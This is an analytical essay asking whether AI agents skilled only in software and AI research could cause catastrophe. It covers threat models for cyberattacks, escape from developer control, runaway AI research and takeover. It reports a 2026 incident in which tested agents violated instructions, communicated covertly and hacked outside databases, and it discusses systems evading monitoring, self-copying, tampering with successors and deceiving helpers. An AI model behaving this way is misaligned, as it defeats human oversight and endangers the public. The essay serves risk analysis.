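# Whether AI autonomy in software and research alone is enough to be dangerous

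## What do skeptics grant about software agents, and what is the reply?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction between them. The most familiar agents write software. For example, when a programmer describes a bug to Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, and revises the code if the tests fail. Many skeptics of the more dramatic forecasts about AI accept that agents are now strong at this work and at the closely related research that produces new AI models. They deny that this skill amounts to general agency, which is the ability to pursue goals competently in most tasks and settings, including unfamiliar ones.

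Others reply that this gap is not very reassuring, because software, cyber operations and AI research are the fields that matter most for danger. They argue that an AI system could be poor at nearly everything else and still cause a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means death on a very large scale, or a takeover in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse.

### What the words mean

Part of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, and he thought they differed because Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or intern one would hire (Willison 2025). A system that can work through a programming job alone is an agent in a looser sense, but it can still fall far short of Karpathy's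 definition.

Autonomy is how much a system gets done between one human decision and the next. It varies a good deal by task, even inside one company. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a model), 35% of tasks that involved launching one, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

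A person is still the obvious example of general agency. A good office manager can fix the accounts, placate a supplier and find a new building when the lease falls through, though nobody trained her to find buildings.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause or substantially enable catastrophic harm, through misuse or through the system's own actions. Skill at finding unknown flaws in software is one candidate. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), reports that AI systems found thousands of these flaws in widely used programs in 2026. Such a capability can be dangerous without general agency, or even much autonomy, because a criminal can direct the work. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who are skeptical of talk of AI systems acting on their own motives, grants that "software need not be autonomous,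 much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

### What the skeptics concede

Williams concedes a great deal. He accepts that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. In mathematics, he points to a computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems. He also cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. Williams writes that this second proof has passed independent verification, but *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams at about the same time, still called the claim unverified.

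Williams doubts a set of beliefs he calls the "superintelligence perspective". People who hold it expect AI systems to automate most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. They expect this loop to produce machines far more capable than the ablest humans, and the world to change radically very soon after that. Williams thinks the arguments against these beliefs apply, at most, to speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, and the resulting systems may be more uneven and less powerful. He knows of no decisive argument for his own side.

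Karpathy instead named abilities that agents lacked. *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes his list from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input besides text, and "can't use computers properly". They also had no continual learning, so a user could not tell them something and expect them to remember it. He still expected working agents in about a decade.

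That list describes the agents of October 2025 and may not apply to those of late 2026. Confident statements about what AI cannot do have dated quickly. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, put the chance of this happening by 2025 at only 2.3%.

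An objection about reliability appears in the discussion around *Misplaced panic over AI progress* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models. A system that succeeds half the time at a 16-hour task is a great help to a researcher who checks every result and discards the failures, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. This is a good reason to expect businesses to adopt such systems slowly. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because an attacker can also make a hundred attempts and keep only the successes, as long as the failures don't reveal him.

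In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also grants very rapid progress in software engineering and AI research, but he expects organisations to take decades to adapt to it.

### How uneven the skills are

Most of these exchanges refer to a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records or estimates these times for a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI engineering, and then runs each model on the same tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts) gives early values of about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about five minutes for the first GPT-4. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya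 Cotra, March 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would, and the number does not mean that it can run unattended for half a day.

The recent values are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that METR more often guessed than measured how long those take humans. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks also score low on METR's 16-point "messiness" scale. Second Thoughts reports that the longer ones in the 2025 version averaged 3.2, with none above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The chart also doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover, as The Star pointed out in *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) to readers who had taken it that way.

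METR has since tried to widen the test by including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying the findings from MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. One explanation is that training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, suits verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a person or a program can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. Code and mathematics offer many such tasks, but choosing a research direction isn't one.

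Tests of broader work give much lower figures. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields with an eight-hour limit on each task. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir) reported that the best agent scored no more than 12 percent. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) cited results on remote freelance projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compared METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of agents.

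| Kind of work | Result in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, at 50% success | about 12 hours of human work (Claude Opus 4.6) | Cotra |
| METR's software tasks, at 80% success | 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | Naam |
| Real tasks inside OpenAI, at 80% success | 16 minutes, after Naam's upward adjustment | Naam |
| Real tasks inside Google, at 80% success | about 9 minutes | Naam |
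| OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours | 35% success in October | OpenAI |
| Professional tasks in 11 fields (GDPx) | 12% for the best agent; zero in law for every model | Tamindir |
| Remote freelance projects | failure on at least 95%, as of April | MIT FutureTech |

These rows are not directly comparable. GDPx covers software engineering and cybersecurity as well as ordinary office work, and SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of two leading models. The filters probably don't explain the zero in law, since SemiAnalysis located their effect in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The freelance figure predates several newer models. Some of the numbers are also changing quickly, with OpenAI's rising from 13% in March to 35%.

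The rows from inside OpenAI and Google complicate both sides' arguments. They cover AI companies' own work, where skeptics usually concede the most, yet agents look far weaker there than on METR's chart. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. But Naam puts the full gap between extrapolations of the chart and the companies' figures at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which is more than that difference explains. Skeptics who concede that agents are capable across all software work may therefore be conceding too much.

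### The reply in three premises

Someone who thinks agents dangerous can accept that they are useless at law and mediocre at freelance work. The argument runs on three premises:

1. Some routes to catastrophe run wholly through computers.
2. Agents are, or soon will be, strong enough in software, cyber operations and AI research to follow those routes.
3. Automated research can develop whatever other abilities a catastrophe requires, or people can supply them.

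The premises combine in two ways. In the direct version, which needs only the first two premises, the digital action is itself catastrophic. An agent breaks into systems that very many lives depend on, either because a criminal told it to or in pursuit of some goal of its own.

The closest real event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Breakthrough Journal describes agents that violated instructions, communicated covertly and hacked into outside databases, though its writers see little evidence of volition. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more alarmed in the lectures that make up *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He says the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were a view of humans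 as obstacles and the ambition to take over fully. The harm was nowhere near catastrophic. The incident is much stronger evidence for the second premise, about what agents can do, than for the first.

In the indirect version, AI research produces the abilities that present agents lack. Agents that are good at software take over more and more of the work of producing better AI systems (AI R&D automation). Their successors do this work better, and the cycle repeats (recursive self-improvement). At some point it produces systems with abilities that nobody had to build by hand, and those systems do the harm. Christiano expects AI research to go the way mathematics has gone, and he lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages that AI systems might then hold over humanity. Cotra, quoted by Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked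 out. Should they be?* (2026), similarly expects the systems that emerge from this cycle to "very quickly develop novel weapons and very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

Here the first premise is narrower, because only the research has to run through computers; the catastrophe may involve laboratories, factories or armies. In exchange, the argument depends mostly on the third premise and the pace of the loop. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones reports that one skeptic thought the assessment was "missing too much", and that Cotra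 also wants far more and better evidence.

### What a skeptic has to deny

Pointing out that agents lack general agency does not rebut the direct version unless the skeptic can also show that a catastrophic attack requires it. A skeptic could instead deny that any purely digital act reaches the necessary scale, perhaps because people would restore systems from backups and run essential services by hand. Or the skeptic could deny the second premise and hold that agents that do well on tidy tests will fail against networks with competent defenders. The skeptic could also deny that agents' skill gives them control over events, as Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do when they separate capability from power in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

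The indirect version leaves more places to object. A skeptic can argue that humans will keep doing the parts of AI research that can't be checked quickly, and that those parts will set the pace for the rest. METR's result on the design of evaluations and OpenAI's statement that humans remain central to its research both give this some support. A skeptic can also accept that research will speed up but doubt what it would yield. Continual learning might depend on an idea that quick experiments can't produce, or a skill might require experience of the physical world that software can't replace. This second objection is not enough on its own, because the third premise also allows for people who supply the missing ability because someone pays, deceives or persuades them.

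Williams is skeptical about the timing ("soon") in the second premise and about how much the loop would deliver, but he does not deny any of the three premises. He accepts that the believers could therefore be right, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

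## Which routes to catastrophe need only a computer?

The argument's first premise is that some routes to catastrophe need only a computer. Testing this premise requires writing out each route as a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a given harm.

Public lists of these harms overlap a good deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) briefing for policymakers, lists large-scale cyber operations, manipulation through synthetic media, and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead sorts harms by whether they come from people misusing AI systems, from systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend (misalignment), or from many systems and institutions together producing a harm that nobody chose.

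None of this shows where physical work is needed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer by splitting each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a CBRN attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, which exists on a computer. The event is the release of a harmful substance, which happens in the physical world, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

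### Seven threat models, step by step

The table similarly divides seven threat models into steps, marked D for digital, P for physical, and H for steps that people take or fail to take. The marks are judgments, and a real case could skip steps or take them in another order.

| Threat model | Steps | Can it finish on a computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Find a flaw (D); break in (D); reach the control systems (D); shut the service down (D); power or water stops (P); operators fail to restore it in time (H) | The attack can. Mass death also requires a wide and long outage. |
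| Biological attack | Get technical advice (D); obtain materials (H, P); produce the weapon (H, P); release it (H, P) | No |
| Runaway AI R&D | Write code and run experiments (D); train a better system (D); repeat (D); supply more chips and power (H, P) | The loop can, for as long as existing chips suffice. The harm comes later. |
| Escape from the developer's control | Evade monitoring (D); copy itself elsewhere (D); pay for computing (D); someone hosts it, knowingly or not (H) | The escape can. The harm comes later. |
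| Seizure of power by a small group | Gain command of AI systems (H); use them in place of staff who might refuse (D); coerce opponents (H, P); everyone else complies (H) | No |
| Mass manipulation | Write messages (D); spread them (D); people believe them (H); people act on them (H) | The campaign can. The harm depends on what people do. |
| Takeover by AI systems | Gain access to many networks (D); win or deceive helpers (D, H); control weapons and industry (P); keep running without human consent (P) | Only if enough of the machinery is already online |

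In the first row, an attacker, which could be a person or an AI system, finds a flaw in software that a power company uses. The attacker breaks in, works across the network to the machines that control the supply, and sends a command that cuts the power. All of these steps happen on a computer. The command then has physical effects, as breakers open and pumps stop, but the attacker doesn't need a body to cause them because the company has already connected its equipment to a network.

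After that the outcome depends on how people respond. Engineers isolate the control system, restore it from backups, or operate substation equipment by hand, while hospitals switch to generators. An attacker who can act only through the network can no longer control anything the engineers disconnect. To kill on a very large scale, it would have to hit many operators at once and then stop them from recovering. Grey and Segerie count an attack that cripples a nation's infrastructure among the catastrophic risks. Yet they use "catastrophic" only for harm to roughly 10% of the world's population, and only India and China have that many people.

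The planning and technical advice for a biological attack are digital, but somebody has to obtain materials, produce the weapon and release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, treats expertise as the part that AI might supply. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. Another covers novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model meets that threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists.

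In both cases, people still do the deploying. The danger is uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from access to an AI system, and only trials can measure it. Chin therefore classes CBRN risk as one that humans cause deliberately with the help of a capable model. An AI system acting on its own would have to get someone to do the laboratory work, by hiring, deceiving or threatening them, or control machines that could do it. This route can't be completed on a computer alone, but it is still dangerous because some people would be willing to do the rest.

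Runaway AI research and escape are almost entirely digital, but neither hurts anyone by itself. The research loop could run for some time on chips that a company already owns, and the result would be a more capable system in a data centre. The harm begins when that system, or someone who commands it, takes another of the routes in the table. An escaped system also depends on people, because somebody owns the machines it runs on and pays for the electricity, even if they don't know what the machines are running.

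### What developers and regulators watch for

AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities that would lead them to strengthen their safeguards. If robotics or general agency were necessary for catastrophe, one might expect these documents to track them closely. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It also includes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Chin lists the Code's four systemic risks, and *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 13 model capabilities that developers should consider when assessing those risks.

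| Framework | Main categories | Robotics | General agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | Only as a field of research that AI might automate | "Moderate" autonomy, as part of the misalignment threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Absent | Long-range autonomy, in a secondary list for research |
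| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI R&D; misalignment | Absent | No category of its own |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Control of physical systems, among the 13 capabilities | Autonomy, learning new tasks and long-horizon planning, among the 13 capabilities |

Robotics is not a main category anywhere, and general agency appears only as separate parts. To be on OpenAI's main list, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy. OpenAI did not yet consider long-range autonomy to meet all of these criteria.

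Anthropic's automated R&D threshold concerns systems that could replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company tests only for AI research, and it gives two reasons. The first is that AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems and is easier to assess. The second is that faster AI research could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly, which is the indirect version of the argument. The first reason is partly about convenience, and it leaves open how dangerous automated robotics research would be.

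Anthropic would treat this threshold as crossed if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also do so if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was a plausible cause, and further acceleration looked likely. In July 2026 the company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

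The misalignment threshold bears more directly on whether a dangerous system has to be general. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but only a moderate capacity for goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence people use to judge safety. On this account, much of the danger comes from where a system is deployed and what it can access, so a moderately capable system with extensive access could be a bigger risk than a more capable one without it.

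Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the other three frameworks all have a cyber category. The omission is only weak evidence against the view that cyberattacks are the clearest purely digital route to catastrophe, because Anthropic presents the policy as covering the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other dangers elsewhere.

We also can't infer much from the absence of robotics in companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified, and they tended to concentrate on preset categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. A danger can be missing from such a list because the company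 considered it and set it aside, or because the company never looked for it.

Public tests do little to fill the gap. Prandi and colleagues sorted 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the EU Code's categories and found none that tested evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Their sample consisted of question sets and left out coding benchmarks, so we can conclude little from it about the specialised tests that companies and institutes run on agents. Still, the public can learn almost nothing about the mostly digital rows of the table from a high score on a familiar benchmark.

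### How experts rank the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one.

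Three risks shared the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. These gaps are too small to support a strict ranking. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and at 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

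The survey listed "dangerous capabilities" as a single item, so its results cannot be used to rank the abilities within it. These were deception, weapons development and acquisition, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances) and self-proliferation. A system could exercise most of these through a screen and a network connection. Acquiring weapons is the obvious exception, and the list does not include skill with robots. Grey and Segerie's own selection of dangerous capabilities includes agency, which the survey's list omits, along with deception, situational awareness, power seeking and autonomous replication.

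The 21.5% figure includes outcomes other than mass death. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A cyberattack that emptied bank accounts could qualify without killing anyone. They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than other experts do. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths.

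### What extinction would take

RAND, an American research organisation, set a far higher standard in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in causing extinction, not whether it would try.

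The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) presents the project as a set of simulations. Vermeer's description is closer to a feasibility analysis of three known threats:

- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that even the launch of all 12,000-odd warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too many and too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
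- **Pandemics.** The team judged these a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would be, if an AI system could arrange their production and evade international monitoring.

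The team also concluded that an AI system would have to do all four of these things to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. And it would have to keep operating without human support, because society would collapse well before the last people died.

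Only the first of these happens entirely within the software. Persuasion can happen over a network, but it works only if people respond. A system might gain control of a chemical plant through hacking, employees or ownership, but the plant has to exist already. Survival without people is much harder, since data centres need power, spare parts and repairs. Skill at coding and AI research would not meet these conditions directly, though it might help a system meet them later.

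Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the RAND study examines the wrong moment. It argues that once AI systems had taken control, they would need little technology to kill everyone. They could order one part of the population to kill another, as human regimes have done in many genocides, and they would have no reason to hurry. This is a good objection to treating extinction as a separate technical feat. But it assumes the takeover, which is the hard step for a software agent, and does not show that anyone could do this from a computer.

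RAND's conclusion is also less reassuring than it seems, because its bar is human extinction. Vermeer calls the nuclear scenario cataclysmic, and his team set it aside only because some people would survive. A war that killed half of humanity would not meet that bar, though it would be a catastrophe by almost any other definition.

### Beginning on a computer and finishing there

Most of the seven threat models can begin on a computer, but whether any can be completed there depends on how bad the outcome has to be. If a loss of $100 billion is enough, it is easy to accept that a computer could suffice, because a cyberattack can destroy money and data without any physical act by the attacker. An attacker could also cause mass death by purely digital means, but only where vital equipment is online and the people who run it cannot restore it in time. Every route to lasting takeover or extinction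 that these accounts describe needs physical machinery or human help.

A skeptic can therefore reject the strict form of the premise for most rows of the table. This weakens the overall argument less than it might seem, because companies have already connected some of the necessary machines to networks, and the third premise allows for people doing the rest. The help required varies greatly between rows. A biological attack might need one small team with a laboratory, while a takeover would need something closer to an army and the industry to supply it.

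## Is general agency needed, or is narrow superhuman skill enough?

A system can be dangerous without general agency, at least on one of the most detailed accounts of how AI could take over. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked when an AI system might seek power over people because something is wrong with its goals. He looked for three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. It doesn't have to excel at all of them.
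- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is accurate enough to show what the system would gain from having power. It could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

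The combination worries Carlsmith because power helps with almost any objective. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to correct it, whereas contamination from a reactor meltdown does terrible damage but doesn't resist cleanup. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, so people have a much better chance of noticing and containing the problem. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

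### Which conditions does a software agent meet?

Agentic planning is the easiest to establish, because Carlsmith defined it broadly. He did not require long-term or constant goals, or a body. He counted AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it chooses moves by modelling their outcomes. A coding agent that plans a fix, tests it and revises it also qualifies. A model that only writes a business plan on request does not, because it isn't choosing its words to make the plan succeed.

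It is less clear whether today's systems have advanced capability. Hacking is on Carlsmith's list, so a system superhuman at hacking but incompetent at everything else would qualify. Today's systems are already very strong at finding flaws in software, which is one part of hacking. In AI research, judging by the success rates OpenAI reports for its own agents, they are still far from outperforming the best researchers.

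AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Language models learn from huge amounts of text about companies, computers and governments, and Carlsmith noted that this training makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its situation. Current models can discuss both of his test questions fluently. It is harder to tell whether an agent uses that knowledge when it plans. The covert messages in the Hugging Face attack suggest that the agents had some awareness of being watched, but don't show that they were planning to gain lasting power.

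A system confined to software could therefore meet all three conditions, so showing that agents are bad at most jobs isn't enough to dismiss Carlsmith's argument. But Carlsmith deliberately chose weak conditions, and he warned that some systems that met them might not be threatening even in large numbers. He knew of no capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

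### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a much higher bar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategy
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which would include every security team and every other AI system. This is a stricter standard than Carlsmith's, which requires systems to outperform the best individuals.

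Bostrom also argued that a system could use some skills to acquire others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. In his takeover scenario, a system that drives most of its own improvement may acquire any missing superpowers before it makes a long-term plan and begins to hide its intentions. A system that can hack could also steal money and use it to hire people who are good at persuasion. If these methods work, the skills an agent lacks today are weak evidence about what it could get done.

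Readers of the summary discussed a hypothetical AI system that could only trade shares, but did it well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. One thought this would give its owners enough power to fund research into more general AI. Another replied that governments would shut the stock markets before they let one trader dominate them. I find that reply persuasive for trading, because financial wealth depends on other people continuing to honour it, but less persuasive for hacking, because a break-in doesn't need the victim's consent.

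The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, disputed the inference that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom had argued that humans gained great power from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution brought no such gain. He suggested that a superintelligent system might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse, rather than as a human stands to a mouse. This is a reason not to assume that any large gain in ability brings control, but it doesn't show which abilities would fail to bring it.

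### When people supply the agency

An AI system might be dangerous without being able to plan or understand power if somebody else does that part. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had no understanding of politics. The people behind it, who researchers generally believe worked for the American and Israeli governments, chose the target and gathered the intelligence. A more capable system could fill the same role in many more kinds of work, and its owners could copy it cheaply.

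Carlsmith's argument deliberately leaves this case out because he was studying power-seeking that a system's designers did not intend. It seems to me that a person with such a system does form a larger agent with all three of his properties, but in practice this still differs from a system that plans for itself. Police can arrest people, and rivals can bribe them. Conspirators have to send messages and make payments, which leave traces. A person also has limited time to direct AI systems, while a system that plans for itself doesn't have to wait for instructions.

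On the other hand, the human-directed version requires less of the AI, so it could arrive sooner. Better alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because a group seeking power would want an obedient system. Most people who seek power want to live to enjoy it, so a seizure of power is more likely than extinction. There are exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

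### Could specialised services replace a general agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that very high capability might never take the form of a single general agent. He described a future of many AI services, each performing a bounded task. In his example, a translation system might have more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any human, but use it only to translate text. It would have no reason to make plans about the world once it had finished.

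The general ability would come from a service that develops new services. Drexler reasoned that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research, since people do that too. People use improved tools to build better ones, without any system rewriting itself. In a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

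Drexler meant this to be partly reassuring. He thought it made problems about what AI systems might choose to do relatively tractable, although it drew attention to what people might choose to do with them. The risks he lists include services that empower bad actors or make it easier to build dangerous agents. But if his model is right, AI research could also speed itself up without anyone building a general agent.

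Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he doubted that this reliance on services would last. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

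He also expected competition to lead companies to replace human decision-makers. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive, and someone may then give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Carlsmith describes how such a system might run a company even though no single component has the goal of doing so. One component predicts a plan's effect on long-term earnings, another generates plans, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks.

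Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority over strategy, where the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to a human. He accepted that speed often matters more in tactical work. Much of cyber defence and attack is tactical, so people there have a strong reason to let the software act without waiting for them.

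The agents of 2026 don't perfectly fit either writer's picture. Companies train one broad model and then adapt it to jobs such as coding, a pattern Carlsmith noticed with GPT-3. An agent sold for programming may therefore understand much more than programming. But Ngo also thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, so how people assemble the parts still matters.

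### Three hypothetical systems

Real systems mix abilities that are easier to assess separately. The table gives my estimate of the worst plausible harm from three hypothetical systems: a superhuman hacker that makes no plans beyond its current job, a superhuman AI researcher that couldn't run a small shop, and a competent generalist that does most office work about as well as an ordinary employee.

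| System | Acting alone | With human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman hacker, no long-term plans | Large accidental outages and financial losses; lasting control is unlikely | Coordinated attacks on infrastructure; theft of money, secrets and AI models |
| Superhuman AI researcher, poor at practical affairs | Little direct harm; it could tamper with its successors or produce a dangerous one | A decisive lead for whoever owns it, if the research yields what they want |
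| Competent generalist, no superhuman skill | Ordinary crime from one copy; possibly gradual takeover from a great many | Replacement of the staff whom a small group would need to seize and keep power |

Suppose a company asks the hacker to test its network, and the hacker finds that the quickest route is through a supplier. It breaks in there too, and the tool it writes spreads to the supplier's other customers. This could be very expensive, but a system that stops planning when the job ends won't spend the next year evading efforts to clean up the damage. Carlsmith thinks short-term goals weaken the incentive to deceive people or gather resources. He adds that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, so a time limit that is safe for one system may be too long for a faster one.

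The hacker's missing ability, planning weeks ahead, is also easy to supply. A person can do the planning, and an ordinary criminal gang has people capable of it. A program that hands the hacker one job after another might also work. Of the three systems, this one changes most when somebody directs it.

The danger from the AI researcher is harder to judge because the harm would come later, through the models it helps build. It couldn't manage stock or calm an unhappy customer, but it wouldn't need either skill to run experiments in a data centre. If it had goals of its own, it could try to pass them on to the next model. Even without such goals, it might produce a dangerous successor by doing its job well. Whether that successor would have the practical skills the researcher lacks depends on what automated research can achieve.

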